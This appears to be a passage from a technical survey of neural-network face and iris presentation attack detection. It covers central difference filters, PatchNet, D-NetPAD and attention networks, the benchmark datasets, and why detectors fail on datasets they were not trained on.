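Their idea comes from local binary patterns, which record whether each neighbour of a pixel is brighter or darker than the pixel itself. Central difference convolution does something similar with learned weights. Let x₀ be the value at the centre of a small patch, xₙ the values in the patch including the centre, and wₙ the filter weights. The output is:

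y = θ × Σ wₙ(xₙ − x₀) + (1 − θ) × Σ wₙxₙ

The first sum uses only differences from the centre, and the second is an ordinary convolution. The setting θ, between 0 and 1, determines the mix. Take this patch, with all nine weights equal to 1:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 12 | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 12 | 10 |

The ordinary sum is 108. The four corners differ from the centre by −10 and the four sides by −8, so the difference sum is −72. Now add 30 to every pixel. The ordinary sum rises to 378, but the difference sum is still −72, because the 30 cancels out in every subtraction:

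(xₙ + 30) − (x₀ + 30) = xₙ − x₀

Yu and colleagues use θ = 0.7, which keeps part of the ordinary sum, because they consider both intensity and local differences useful. Some of the brightness therefore remains, and the combined output goes from −18 to 63, a change of 81 instead of 270. The cancellation works only when the same amount is added to every value. A stronger lamp mostly multiplies the light from each point, and doubling every value in the patch would double the difference sum to −144.

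Rearranging the formula turns the new filter into an ordinary convolution with the same number of weights and a centre weight lower by θ × Σ wₙ. In the example, the centre weight drops from 1 to −5.3. An ordinary network could learn the same filter, so any benefit must come from making such filters easier to find in training.

Yu and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their filters. Each takes a single frame and outputs a 32 × 32 depth map, whose mean is the score. On Protocol 1, where the lighting changes, the ACER was 3.8% with ordinary filters and 1.0% with central differences. The 1.0% is probably a little optimistic, because they chose θ = 0.7 for giving the lowest error on this protocol and then reported that same error as their test result. A second version, CDCN++, whose layers they chose by automated search, reached 0.2%.

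Some of the same researchers later argued that using all neighbours at once in the filter is redundant and makes training less effective (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021, *Dual-Cross Central Difference Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*). They split the filter into two, one using horizontal and vertical neighbours and the other using diagonal ones. Neither version solves the problem with masks, which comes from the depth target.

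### Small patches at full resolution

Most detectors resize each face to a fixed size, which can destroy print dots and other fine traces of a copy. *PatchNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving its network a 160 × 160 pixel square cut from the original image, altered only by flips and rotations. Cutting the squares at random also produces many different training examples from each face, which matters when a training set has only 15 to 90 people.

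The network is trained to predict a combination of camera and material, rather than live or attack. One older dataset has three levels of camera quality and two attack materials, which gives three live classes and six attack classes. To reduce its loss, the network has to recognise how different cameras and materials look up close.

For each class, the network learns a reference vector and calculates the cosine similarity between it and the patch's vector. During training, Wang and colleagues subtract a margin from the similarity to the correct class, so that class has to score clearly higher than the others. The margin is 0.4 for live classes and 0.1 for attacks, so live patches form tight groups while attacks, which vary more, can spread out. A second loss trains the network to produce similar vectors for two patches from the same image. At test time, the detector adds up the probabilities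 of all live classes for each of nine patches and averages the nine results.

PatchNet made no errors on Protocol 1 of OULU-NPU. But the test set has only 20 people, so if each person counts as one independent observation, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. On the SiW protocol that trains on prints and tests on replays, or the reverse, PatchNet had an ACER of 2.5% and the central difference network had 1.7%.

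| Detector | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 | Protocol 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and pulse (2018) | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| DeepPixBiS (2019) | 0.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Central difference network (2020) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| CDCN++ (2020) | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| PatchNet (2022) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

These published ACERs on OULU-NPU fell over four years, but the table can't show how much each network's main idea contributed, because the networks also differ in size, starting weights and number of frames.

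Training PatchNet requires knowing the camera and material used for every image, and those records are not always available. It is also unclear how finely to divide the classes. Wang and colleagues treated all six OULU-NPU phones as one camera class because their image quality was similar. When Yu and colleagues labelled prints and replays separately in their grid, the result was no better than with two classes. Averaging nine patches could also weaken the evidence of an attack that covers only a small part of the face.

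### Vision transformers

George and Marcel (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing*, returned to the simple binary loss but used a different network. They wanted a detector that could handle attacks and surroundings missing from its training data. Little labelled data was available, so they started with a vision transformer that others had trained on a large set of general images. They cut each 224 × 224 face image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, replaced the transformer's last layer with one that outputs a single probability, and trained only that layer, using cross-entropy. Retraining the whole network gave worse results, probably because there were too few face images for so many weights.

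PatchNet classifies each patch separately and averages the results, while the transformer exchanges information between all patches before classifying the face as a whole.

George and Marcel tested their detector within one collection, HQ-WMCA, leaving one type of attack out of training each time. The collection includes masks, makeup and tattoos, so the results are not comparable with those on OULU-NPU. The mean ACER was 9.2% for the transformer, 15.6% for DeepPixBiS and 24.6% for ResNet, which, like the transformer, had only its last layer trained. The transformer's features already separated many attacks from live faces before any training on attacks.

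A transformer can compare any patch of an image with any other. *NAS-FAS* (2020) warns that such unrestricted comparisons easily lead to features that describe the face but are unrelated to the attack. Central differences, by contrast, restrict the network to one kind of local comparison. Later researchers have tried to bring local detail back into transformers, for example with training losses for individual patches.

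### Designs still in use as baselines

DeepPixBiS is still competitive with much larger networks. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* retrained it in 2026 as a specialist baseline and compared it with 24 large pretrained networks, each given only a new last layer. DeepPixBiS had a mean in-dataset ACER of 3.4% over four collections. Only one of the large networks did better, at 1.6%, and it has 5.5 billion weights, compared with about 3 million for DeepPixBiS.

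Binary cross-entropy is also still used. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* adapts CLIP, a transformer pretrained on images and captions, with this loss and uses the result as the direct baseline for its own method. The final detector in that method still gives a single live-or-attack output, although it was trained on further targets.

It is less clear how much the other designs are used. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) cites both PatchNet and central difference networks, but a citation is weaker evidence of use than a new training run. In *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models*, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe pixel-wise, depth-based and patch-based networks as practical baselines when the detector has to be small, but add that these networks often overfit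 to the conditions in which their training images were taken.

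## How do neural networks tell a live iris from a fake or a patterned lens?

An iris camera lights the eye with near-infrared lamps and records a greyscale image, often 640 × 480 pixels. The image lacks the colour distortions that help reveal a copied face, so an iris detector has to rely on texture, shape and reflections.

In a printed eye, the skin, eyelashes and iris are all the same ink on one flat sheet. An e-ink display, as used in e-readers, also replaces the whole eye region with a flat surface. It reflects the camera's light much as paper does, so it appears in the image, unlike a phone screen. Artificial eyes made of glass or plastic have a realistic shape but often a very simple iris pattern. Sharma and Ross (2020) argue in *D-NetPAD* that a living iris has intricate detail at many scales, which prints, artificial eyes and cosmetic lenses all lack.

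A textured contact lens puts a false texture over the iris only. The eyelids, eyelashes, pupil and white of the eye still belong to a living person, so signs of life don't reveal the attack. In their 2020 review, Boyd and colleagues describe an experiment in which textured lenses were the hardest attack to classify. They suggest that prints may be easier because the printed pattern is visible across the whole image.

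### Clear lenses

A clear contact lens corrects the wearer's sight and is not an attack instrument. *Detecting Clear Contact Lenses for Iris Recognition* (Farmanifard and Ross, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 140 million contact lens wearers worldwide. The natural iris texture stays visible through a clear lens, and the only trace of the lens is a faint change in reflected light near the limbus, the border between the iris and the white of the eye.

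Clear lenses also reduce recognition accuracy far less than textured ones. Farmanifard and Ross ran a commercial matcher on four sets of images of eyes with and without clear lenses, and its equal error rates were between 0.5% and 2.3%. On the worst of the four sets, the mean match score for two images of the same eye fell from 830 to 650 when one image showed a clear lens. They therefore propose detecting clear lenses to correct the match score, not to reject the wearer. A presentation attack detector should accept these people, and each one it rejects adds to its BPCER.

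### Texture codes designed by hand

Before neural networks became common, researchers described iris texture with hand-designed features, and binarised statistical image features (BSIF) were among the most widely used. BSIF applies a small set of filters, derived from the statistics of natural images, around each pixel. Each filter contributes one bit, 1 if its response is positive and 0 otherwise, so eight filters give every pixel a code from 0 to 255. A histogram then counts how often each code occurs. A printed lens pattern changes these counts, and a simple classifier learns which histograms belong to attacks. Anand and colleagues note that a version with filters of several sizes performed strongly against prints and textured lenses under controlled conditions. However, the filters don't adapt to the attacks, and a histogram of the whole image discards the position of each code. Some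 later detectors kept the codes and used neural networks to process them.

### D-NetPAD

Sharma and Ross built D-NetPAD from standard parts. Commercial software finds the centre and radius of the iris. D-NetPAD then crops the image to that region, resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels and passes it to DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, where a high score indicates an attack. It is trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

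DenseNet has four blocks, and each layer in a block reuses the outputs of all the earlier ones. Fine texture from the first layers therefore remains available alongside the larger patterns that later layers detect. Reuse also reduces the number of weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise a small collection of iris images. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million weights, compared with 144 million in VGG19, an older network that Sharma and Ross also tested.

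The main test used 2,963 bona fide images and 352 attacks, half of them artificial eyes and half cosmetic lenses. The camera model was the same as in most of the training data, but six of the ten lens types were new. With the threshold set to allow 0.2% false alarms, D-NetPAD detected 98.6% of the attacks, and ResNet101, a larger convolutional network, detected 96.9%. The difference is only six images, since D-NetPAD missed five attacks and ResNet101 missed 11.

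D-NetPAD made few errors. It raised four false alarms, three for people wearing clear lenses and one for an image with glare from glasses. The five attacks it missed were all cosmetic lenses of one type, and cropping had removed part of the lens pattern before the network received the image.

Sharma and Ross also blurred the test images to test how much D-NetPAD depends on fine detail. Its detection rate fell only to 96.9% with mild blurring and to 81.6% with strong blurring, while ResNet101's fell to 71.7%. They take this as evidence that D-NetPAD has overfitted less to the fine detail of its training images. However, random noise affected D-NetPAD as much as it did the other networks. D-NetPAD detected 59.2% of attacks in noisy images, and ResNet101 detected 62.6%.

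### Pixel-wise labels with attention

Fang, Damer and colleagues at Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute, applied the idea behind the face detector DeepPixBiS to irises in *Iris Presentation Attack Detection by Attention-based and Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision Network* (2021). They suspected that using a single label per image encourages overfitting and weakens the network's response to small local differences.

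Their simpler version, PBS, keeps the first two blocks of DenseNet-121. Like DeepPixBiS, it learns the image's label both in every cell of a 14 × 14 grid and in a single output, but here the single output serves as the score. The loss is:

L = 0.2 × (mean smooth L1 loss over the 196 cells) + 0.8 × (cross-entropy of the single output)

If a cell differs from its target by e, the smooth L1 loss is e²/2 when e is below 1 and e − ½ when it is larger. A cell that is wrong by 3 adds 2.5 instead of the 4.5 that e²/2 would give, so one bad cell has less influence on training.

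PBS gives every cell equal importance, which suits a print better than a patterned lens. If an image of a lens includes the person's real eyelids and skin, the "attack" label is wrong for those cells, as it is for the real skin around printed glasses. The full version, A-PBS, adds attention, a set of weights that strengthens the features at some positions and weakens them at others. It applies attention at three depths of the network, with filters of 7 × 7, 5 × 5 and 3 × 3, and combines the three weighted sets of features to produce the grid. The network learns the weights from the same loss, so nobody has to label the important positions by hand.

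Fang and colleagues made heatmaps of a few randomly chosen images to see which regions affected the decision. For PBS, these regions covered almost the whole iris and pupil, while for A-PBS they moved towards the ring of the iris. Attention is meant to cause this shift, but a few images are weak evidence that it does. *Attention-Guided Network for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) had already added attention layers to DenseNet-121, but trained it with only one label per image.

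### Two versions of the same image

A team from the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture brought out iris texture in a different way. The detector it entered in the 2023 *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* takes both the original image and a copy whose contrast has been enhanced by contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE). CLAHE spreads out the grey levels separately in each small area of the image, which makes faint texture in dark areas easier to see. It limits how far it spreads them so that slight noise doesn't turn into strong patterns.

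Each version goes through its own network, such as the 18-layer ResNet18, which produces a set of features and a prediction. The detector then merges the two sets of features to make a third prediction, and a final module combines the predictions into one score. The team trained the detector on 74,278 images from about ten collections and sampled them so that bona fide images and attacks appeared equally often.

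The enhanced copy adds no information, so any benefit must come from making faint texture easier to learn, as with the central difference filters used for faces. The competition report gives no result for the same detector without the second image, so the size of that benefit is unknown. Fraunhofer's entry, a version of A-PBS, also used CLAHE, but only to vary its training images. Each entry won one of the competition's two rankings.

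### The whole eye or only the iris

Cropping to the iris preserves resolution. Suppose the iris is 240 pixels wide in an image 640 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole image to a width of 224 pixels leaves 84 pixels across the iris, but a tight crop can give the iris nearly all 224. The crop also removes eyelids, skin and background, which could interfere with detection.

Cropping the image to the iris can also remove evidence, as with the lenses D-NetPAD missed, and it depends on software that finds the iris correctly. Anand and colleagues had to correct about 13% of their automatic segmentations by hand, which would not be possible at an unattended border gate. Boyd and colleagues report that adding the surrounding eye region to the iris gave a detector useful extra information and strong results on other datasets.

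Anand and colleagues tested two large pretrained networks, each trained in two ways, on images of the whole eye region and on segmented irises. The test images came from a Clarkson University collection left out of training. Detection equal error rates (D-EERs) ranged from 2.3% to 16.4% with the whole eye region and from 19.8% to 43.0% with the segmented iris. The training data included an older Clarkson collection from the same camera model, so similar framing in the training and test images may explain part of the difference.

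A larger picture also gives the network more chances to learn something irrelevant. Images from the IrisGuard AD100, a common iris camera, have the maker's name in a corner, and several cameras fill the edges with grey bars. If most of the attacks in a training set came from one camera, a network could learn to detect that camera's marks, much as a face attack detector can learn to detect the bezel of a screen.

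Whether a crop or the full image works best can depend on the task. Farmanifard and Ross use D-NetPAD on an iris crop to find patterned lenses, then a second network on the full image to separate clear lenses from bare eyes, because the edge of a clear lens may lie outside the crop. The second step classified 87.5% to 98.2% of images correctly, depending on the collection. They credit this accuracy to a mask that blanks out everything except the iris, the pupil and a narrow band above and below, but their own figures do not support this. With the EfficientNet network, the system classified 87.3% of images from one camera correctly without the mask and 68.2% with it.

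### Using human attention in training

Attention weights and crops both restrict which parts of an image affect the decision. Saliency-guided training does this with guidance from people about which regions matter. *CYBORG* (2021) introduced the method and used it to detect computer-generated faces. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) extended it to irises and chest X-rays.

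For the iris version, students and staff at the University of Notre Dame with no training in the task judged whether each eye was normal and marked the regions that supported their decision. The researchers kept only the marks from correct answers and averaged them into a heatmap H, so a spot marked by three of four people has a value of 0.75. This produced 765 annotated images, 198 of them bona fide and the rest from seven categories of attack or abnormal eye.

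The network needs a comparable map of its own. Its last convolutional layer produces N small grids of features, f₁ to f_N, and its final layer has a weight for each grid and class. The class activation map is the weighted sum for the class that the network predicts:

M = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

M is high wherever the features raise the score of that class. The training program scales M and H to values between 0 and 1, shrinks H to the size of M (7 × 7 cells in DenseNet-121), and adds their difference to the loss:

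L = (1 − α) × d(H, M) − α ln p

Here p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class, d measures how much the two maps differ, and α sets the balance. When α = 1, this is ordinary training.

Two networks might both give the correct class a probability of 0.9. One relies on the iris, as people do, and its map differs from theirs by 0.1. The other relies on the eyelid, and its map differs by 0.4. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.11 for both. With α = 0.5, which weights cross-entropy and map difference equally, the combined losses are 0.10 and 0.25, so training favours the first network. People are needed only for the training images, and at test time the detector works like any other.

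*CYBORG* used α = 0.5 and the mean squared difference between the maps. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues tried 20 values of α and five ways of comparing the maps. On irises, the best α varied by network, with 0.55 for DenseNet-121 and 0.75 and 0.85 for the other two.

The method indicates which region of the image matters, but not which features in that region distinguish an attack. For a textured lens, the relevant region is the iris, and people would probably mark much of the iris in a bona fide image as well. The network still has to learn the difference between the lens pattern and natural iris texture from the classification term.

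How researchers record human attention also matters. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-drawn marks with eye tracking and with plain masks of the iris that need no human judgement. The instructions for drawing marks asked people to highlight five regions, so some may have added regions that played no part in their decision. Eye tracking records where people look without asking them to choose, but it also picks up stray movements, which the researchers filtered out in some versions. On attack types left out of training, eye tracking reduced the average number of missed attacks and hand-drawn marks did not, although Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues had found gains with hand-drawn marks.

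### The public collections

Most iris detectors learn from the same few near-infrared collections. In the table, LivDet 2017 marks collections from that year's competition.

| Collection | Cameras | Attacks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame, NDCLD13 | LG4000, IrisGuard AD100 | Textured lenses | 5,100 |
| Notre Dame, NDCLD15 | LG4000, IrisGuard AD100 | Textured lenses | 7,300 |
| IIITD-CLI | Cogent, Vista | Textured lenses | 6,570 |
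| Clarkson, LivDet 2017 | LG IrisAccess EOU2200 | Prints, textured lenses | 8,095 |
| Warsaw, LivDet 2017 | IrisGuard AD100 and a laboratory-built camera | Prints | 12,013 |
| IIITD-WVU, LivDet 2017 | Cogent and Vista for training, a mobile IriShield for testing | Prints, textured lenses, prints of lenses | 10,459 |
| CASIA-Iris-Syn | None | Computer-generated irises | 10,000 |

The CASIA images never passed through a camera, so a detector trained on them learns the traces of the image generator rather than those of a physical object. The competition's organisers note that synthetic images are more likely to appear in injection attacks. Access to the Warsaw collection has also changed. Fang and colleagues could not use it in 2021 because European data protection rules had ended its public release, though Anand and colleagues used its training images in 2026.

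Labels also need checking. NDCLD13 has 1,700 images each of eyes with no lens, a clear lens and a textured lens. But Anand and colleagues list 1,700 bona fide images and 3,400 with textured lenses, so they almost certainly counted the clear lenses as attacks. Their figures for NDCLD15 and IIITD-CLI show nearly the same two-to-one ratio. With such labels, a detector that correctly accepts clear lenses appears to miss half of the attacks.

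### Nearly perfect on familiar data

Fang and colleagues tested their networks on the Notre Dame and IIITD-CLI collections, with different people in the training and test sets and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The table gives the HTER on the Notre Dame images and includes local binary patterns, a hand-designed method, for comparison.

| Collection | Local binary patterns | DenseNet | PBS | A-PBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
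| NDCLD15 | 22.43% | 0.86% | 0.54% | 0.07% |
| NDCLD13, LG4000 camera | 0.19% | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| NDCLD13, AD100 camera | 5.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On IIITD-CLI, A-PBS correctly classified 99.7% of images from one camera and all images from the other, compared with 99.4% and 100% for plain DenseNet. Because DenseNet alone makes almost no errors, it is hard to tell from these collections whether pixel-wise labels or attention improve it. Fang and colleagues take the results as a sign that the collections are becoming obsolete.

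Other researchers report similar results. Farmanifard and Ross detected every patterned lens in their test images from four datasets. The dataset with the most patterned-lens images had 268 of them, from at most 22 people. If each person counts as one independent observation, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13%. Dowling and colleagues trained a plain DenseNet-121 on 20,000 images of known attack types and tested it on 2,000 more. Over 12 training runs, it missed an average of 0.7% of attacks while rejecting 1% of bona fide images.

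Overlap between collections can inflate some scores. In the 2017 Notre Dame test, D-NetPAD detected every lens of a familiar type and 99.8% of the unfamiliar ones after its developers pretrained it on a larger pool of data and then adapted it. According to Fang and colleagues, that pool included some of the test images. When trained only on the competition's own training images, D-NetPAD still detected all the familiar lenses, but only 66.6% of the unfamiliar ones.

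## Why do face detectors fail on datasets they were not trained on?

Researchers train most face detectors on small collections of videos from a few rooms and cameras. An in-dataset test uses different people but often the same rooms, cameras, printers and screens. A cross-dataset test changes all of these, and error rates can rise from a few per cent to nearly the level of random guessing.

### The collections

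The first five collections in the table have been standard for years. CelebA-Spoof and SOTERIA are newer and cover more conditions.

| Collection | Year | People | Cameras | Attack instruments | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | One laptop webcam | Prints, screens | Varied |
| CASIA-FASD | 2012 | 50 | Three, from low to high quality | Warped and cut photographs, screens | Varied |
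| MSU-MFSD | 2015 | 35 | A laptop and a phone | Prints, phone and tablet screens | Indoor |
| OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | Six phones | Two printers, two displays | Three sessions, each lit differently |
| SiW | 2018 | 165 | Two | Prints, screens | Varied |
| CelebA-Spoof | 2020 | About 10,000 | More than ten | Prints, screens, masks | Eight recording scenarios for attacks |
| SOTERIA | 2024 | 70 | Five phones | Prints, phone and television screens, projections | Indoor, dim indoor and outdoor |

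In *A Novel and Responsible Dataset for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ramoly, Komaty and colleagues (2024) attribute poor generalisation partly to the available datasets. Many include only a few tens of people, and almost none varies the people, cameras, surroundings and attacks together. CelebA-Spoof is large because it took its bona fide images from the web, without the consent of the people in them. Ramoly and colleagues consider such datasets incompatible with European data protection law, so some researchers can't use them. For their own dataset, SOTERIA, Ramoly and colleagues recorded 8,400 bona fide videos of volunteers and more than 24,000 attacks.

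### Changing one thing at a time

*A Competition on Generalized Software-based Face Presentation Attack Detection in Mobile Scenarios* (Boulkenafet, Komulainen and colleagues, 2017) notes that several detectors made no errors in the first two public competitions, and that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues pointed out the lack of generalisation as early as 2013. According to the paper that introduced *OULU-NPU*, existing datasets had begun to cover varied conditions, but their standard tests did not encourage researchers to measure performance across those conditions.

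OULU-NPU was designed for such measurements. Volunteers held each phone as if unlocking it and recorded five-second videos in three sessions with different lighting and backgrounds. The organisers used 20 people for training, 15 for development and another 20 for testing. All four protocols use this division of people, but each changes different recording conditions.

| Protocol | Training | Test | Test videos, bona fide and attack |
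|---|---|---|---|
| 1, surroundings | Sessions 1 and 2 | Session 3 | 120 and 480 |
| 2, instruments | Printer 1 and display 1 | Printer 2 and display 2 | 360 and 720 |
| 3, camera | Five phones | The remaining phone | 60 and 240 per phone |
| 4, all of these | Sessions 1 and 2, printer 1, display 1, five phones | Session 3, printer 2, display 2, the remaining phone | 20 and 40 per phone |

In Protocols 3 and 4, researchers repeat the experiment six times, leaving out a different phone each time, and report the mean and standard deviation. A detector that does well on Protocol 1 and badly on Protocol 3 probably depends on the camera more than on the lighting.

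Protocol 4 is the hardest protocol, but it also gives the coarsest error rates. With 20 bona fide videos per phone, one wrong rejection raises BPCER by 5 points and ACER by 2.5 points. *Towards Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing from a Frequency Shortcut View* (Cao and Ma, 2025) reports an ACER of 2.5% with a standard deviation of zero, the lowest ACER of the nine detectors it compares. A single rejected bona fide video per phone would produce the same result. PatchNet's ACER of 2.9% is too close to tell which detector is better.

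These protocols vary the printer, the phone and the room, but all the videos come from one project and were recorded with the same procedure. A video from another collection may also differ in framing, distance, length and file format.

### In-dataset and cross-dataset errors

In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, researchers at the Idiap institute trained DeepPixBiS separately on each of four datasets and tested each version on all four. The table gives the ACER at a threshold chosen on development images. The diagonal shows the results for versions tested on the same dataset they were trained on.

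| Trained on | Tested on MSU-MFSD | Tested on CASIA-FASD | Tested on Replay-Attack | Tested on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 7.9% | 47.1% | 49.7% | 36.5% |
| CASIA-FASD | 33.7% | 2.0% | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| Replay-Attack | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| OULU-NPU | 46.6% | 38.4% | 45.1% | 3.8% |

The mean ACER is 3.4% for the four in-dataset tests and 43.1% for the 12 cross-dataset tests. A system that accepted everyone or guessed at random would have an ACER of 50%.

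The OULU-NPU row shows that a new collection raises the error much more than a new session does. The researchers used Protocol 1, so the 3.8% already includes a change of lighting and background. The same trained network had an ACER of 38% to 47% on the other collections.

It is less clear what makes a collection good for training. DeepPixBiS averaged 31.6% on unfamiliar collections after training on CASIA-FASD, 43.3% after training on OULU-NPU, and 53.2% after training on Replay-Attack. The range of cameras alone does not explain this order, since CASIA-FASD has three levels of camera quality, OULU-NPU has six phones, and Replay-Attack has one webcam. The order was different for FSFM-FAS, a vision transformer pretrained on faces and tested in the same benchmark. It averaged 26.9% after training on MSU-MFSD and about 45% after training on either CASIA-FASD or Replay-Attack.

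A detector may also transfer much better from one dataset to another than in the reverse direction. FSFM-FAS had an ACER of 11.1% when trained on MSU-MFSD and tested on Replay-Attack, but 33.2% the other way round. One cross-dataset result is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and a paper that tests only one favourable pair can make a detector look much more robust than it is.

The gap is smaller for the best current networks but still large. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues adapted each of 30 large pretrained image networks to one dataset at a time. The two with the lowest cross-dataset error had an average ACER of 0.4% on the dataset they were adapted to and 19.8% on the others.

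An average over all attacks can hide large differences between attack types. Ramoly and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS on Protocol 4 of OULU-NPU and tested it on SOTERIA. The detector accepted 8.9% of print attacks on OULU-NPU and 64.8% on SOTERIA. It accepted 5.1% of replay attacks on OULU-NPU, compared with 10.2% of phone-screen replays and 41.2% of television-screen replays on SOTERIA.

The same network trained on SOTERIA accepted 11.8% of SOTERIA's own print attacks, 4.1% of those in Replay-Mobile and 20.7% of those in OULU-NPU. The paper concludes that training on SOTERIA produces a more general detector for prints. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report BPCER, the rate at which real people are rejected, for these tests. The network could therefore have accepted fewer prints because it also rejected many more real people. It still accepted 30.6% of Replay-Mobile's screen attacks,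 so the advantage did not extend to every type of attack.

### How a shortcut forms

A network that learns to detect the screen bezel instead of moiré has learned a shortcut, a cue that works on the training data but has no necessary connection with attacks.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 attack images, all taken with camera A, and 1,000 bona fide images, all taken with camera B. Print grain is visible in 800 of the attacks and in none of the bona fide images. A network that used only the grain could be certain about those 800. Of the remaining 1,200 images, 1,000 are bona fide, so its best answer for each is a bona fide probability of 83%. Its average loss would be:

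(1,000 × −ln 0.833 + 200 × −ln 0.167) / 2,000 = 0.27

A network could bring the loss close to zero by recognising the cameras, for example from their colour balance or sensor noise. After that, learning about grain would hardly reduce the loss further.

Testing on new people recorded with the same cameras would not reveal the problem. If camera A again records all the attacks and camera B all the real people, the camera-based network makes no errors and looks better than the grain-based one, which misses 20% of attacks and has an ACER of 10%. In a new collection that uses both cameras equally for both classes, the camera-based network's ACER rises to 50%, while the grain-based network's stays at 10%. If the cameras were swapped, the camera-based network would be wrong every time.

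Other recording conditions can also become shortcuts. Video compression leaves faint block patterns, which distinguish attacks if the attack videos went through different software. The background does too if the researchers recorded attacks in a different room. In CelebA-Spoof, the bona fide images come from the web, while the researchers captured the attacks themselves. An image's source therefore predicts its label, and a network might learn to recognise web photographs instead of living people.

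A detector can also fail without this kind of shortcut. One webcam recorded everything in Replay-Attack, so the camera model cannot predict the label there. But a network trained on it learns only how attacks look through that webcam. Moiré, for example, depends on how the screen's pixels line up with the camera's, so it may look different or disappear with another device. In that case, the network has learned a real sign that the face is a copy, but only in a form that is rare in other datasets.

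Pretrained networks also keep information about which dataset an image came from. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* maps images in two dimensions, placing those with similar network features close together. The images group by dataset, even for the network with the best in-dataset results. A detector could therefore use this information as a shortcut, but the maps don't show whether its final decision relies on it.

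### Removing the background

The background is the easiest suspected shortcut to test, because researchers can crop it away. Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021) did this in *Myope Models* with MobileNet v2, a small convolutional network. They trained it on ten people from ROSE-Youtu, a collection of prints, replays and paper masks recorded with five mobile devices in five lighting conditions, and tested it on another ten. For the cross-dataset test, they used Replay-Attack and NUAA, an older collection of printed photographs of 15 people.

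One version of the network learned only to separate attacks from bona fide images, while the other also learned to classify the type of attack. The table gives the equal error rates of both versions.

| Tested on | Attack or bona fide, face only | Attack or bona fide, with background | Also names the attack type, face only | Also names the attack type, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-Youtu | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
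| NUAA | 22.0% | 13.5% | 23.6% | 3.9% |
| Replay-Attack | 29.4% | 12.3% | 26.1% | 13.9% |

Including the background reduced the error in every cross-dataset comparison, even in the four that used another training method. It should have increased the error on new collections if the networks had mainly memorised the rooms in ROSE-Youtu. Some of the information in the background is probably real evidence of an attack, such as reflections or the edge of a sheet of paper.

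Neto and colleagues also made heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network's decision, using one example each of a replay, a paper mask and a print. The network responded to reflections in the replay, to the paper mask itself (with or without the background), and to a pin that held up the print. A pin does indicate a print in this collection, but only because of how someone set up the recording.

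Cropping changes the size of the face as well as the background, which weakens the comparison. All images were resized to 224 × 224 pixels, so a face takes up fewer pixels when the background is included. The smaller face contains less sensor noise and other fine detail, and losing that detail might itself have made the network less dependent on the original cameras. An experiment that blanked out the background but kept the face the same size would separate the two explanations.

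Cropping images to the face does not solve the problem. Networks trained on face-only images from ROSE-Youtu had an error of 1.3% on that dataset but between 22% and 29% on others. These networks had no background to learn from, so whatever tied them to their training dataset was in the face region.

Neto and colleagues also tried to make the network discard irrelevant information by itself. This version of the network describes each image with two lists of numbers, one that it uses to classify the image and one meant to contain everything else. Training penalises the network if either list can be predicted from the other. With face crops, the error rose from 22.0% to 28.3% on NUAA and fell from 29.4% to 26.0% on Replay-Attack. In the version that also names attack types, the error rose from 23.6% to 35.7% on NUAA and hardly changed on Replay-Attack.

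Such a method is likely to miss shortcuts because it separates information that helps predict the training labels from information that doesn't, and shortcuts help predict them. To exclude camera noise, it would need other information, such as camera labels or examples that break the link between camera and attack.

### Looking for shortcuts in the frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe broad shading and high frequencies describe fine texture. Cao and Ma argue that neural networks tend to rely on whichever frequencies make the training task easiest, and that this limits how well face detectors generalise.

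Cao and Ma examined SSDG, an earlier detector designed to work on datasets it was not trained on. As it trained on MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack, they calculated how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each pixel. They converted the results to frequencies, divided these into bands, and averaged the sensitivity in each band. Over the first 8,000 training steps, SSDG remained sensitive to roughly the same few bands. Cao and Ma's own detector was sensitive to more bands, and the ones it was most sensitive to changed during training.

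They interpret SSDG's narrow frequency range as a shortcut. That may be right, but the narrow range alone doesn't prove it, because real traces of an attack, such as moiré and print grain, are also concentrated in particular frequencies. Removing the frequencies SSDG relies on from the images would test this more directly. If they are a shortcut, the error should rise on the training collections but not on a new one.

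One detector suppresses frequency bands that look like shortcuts during training. It also learns to reconstruct the frequencies of a greyscale version of each colour image, which is meant to preserve fine detail while filtering out the colour style of a particular dataset. When trained on three datasets at a time and tested on the fourth, it had an average half total error rate (HTER) of 7.4%.

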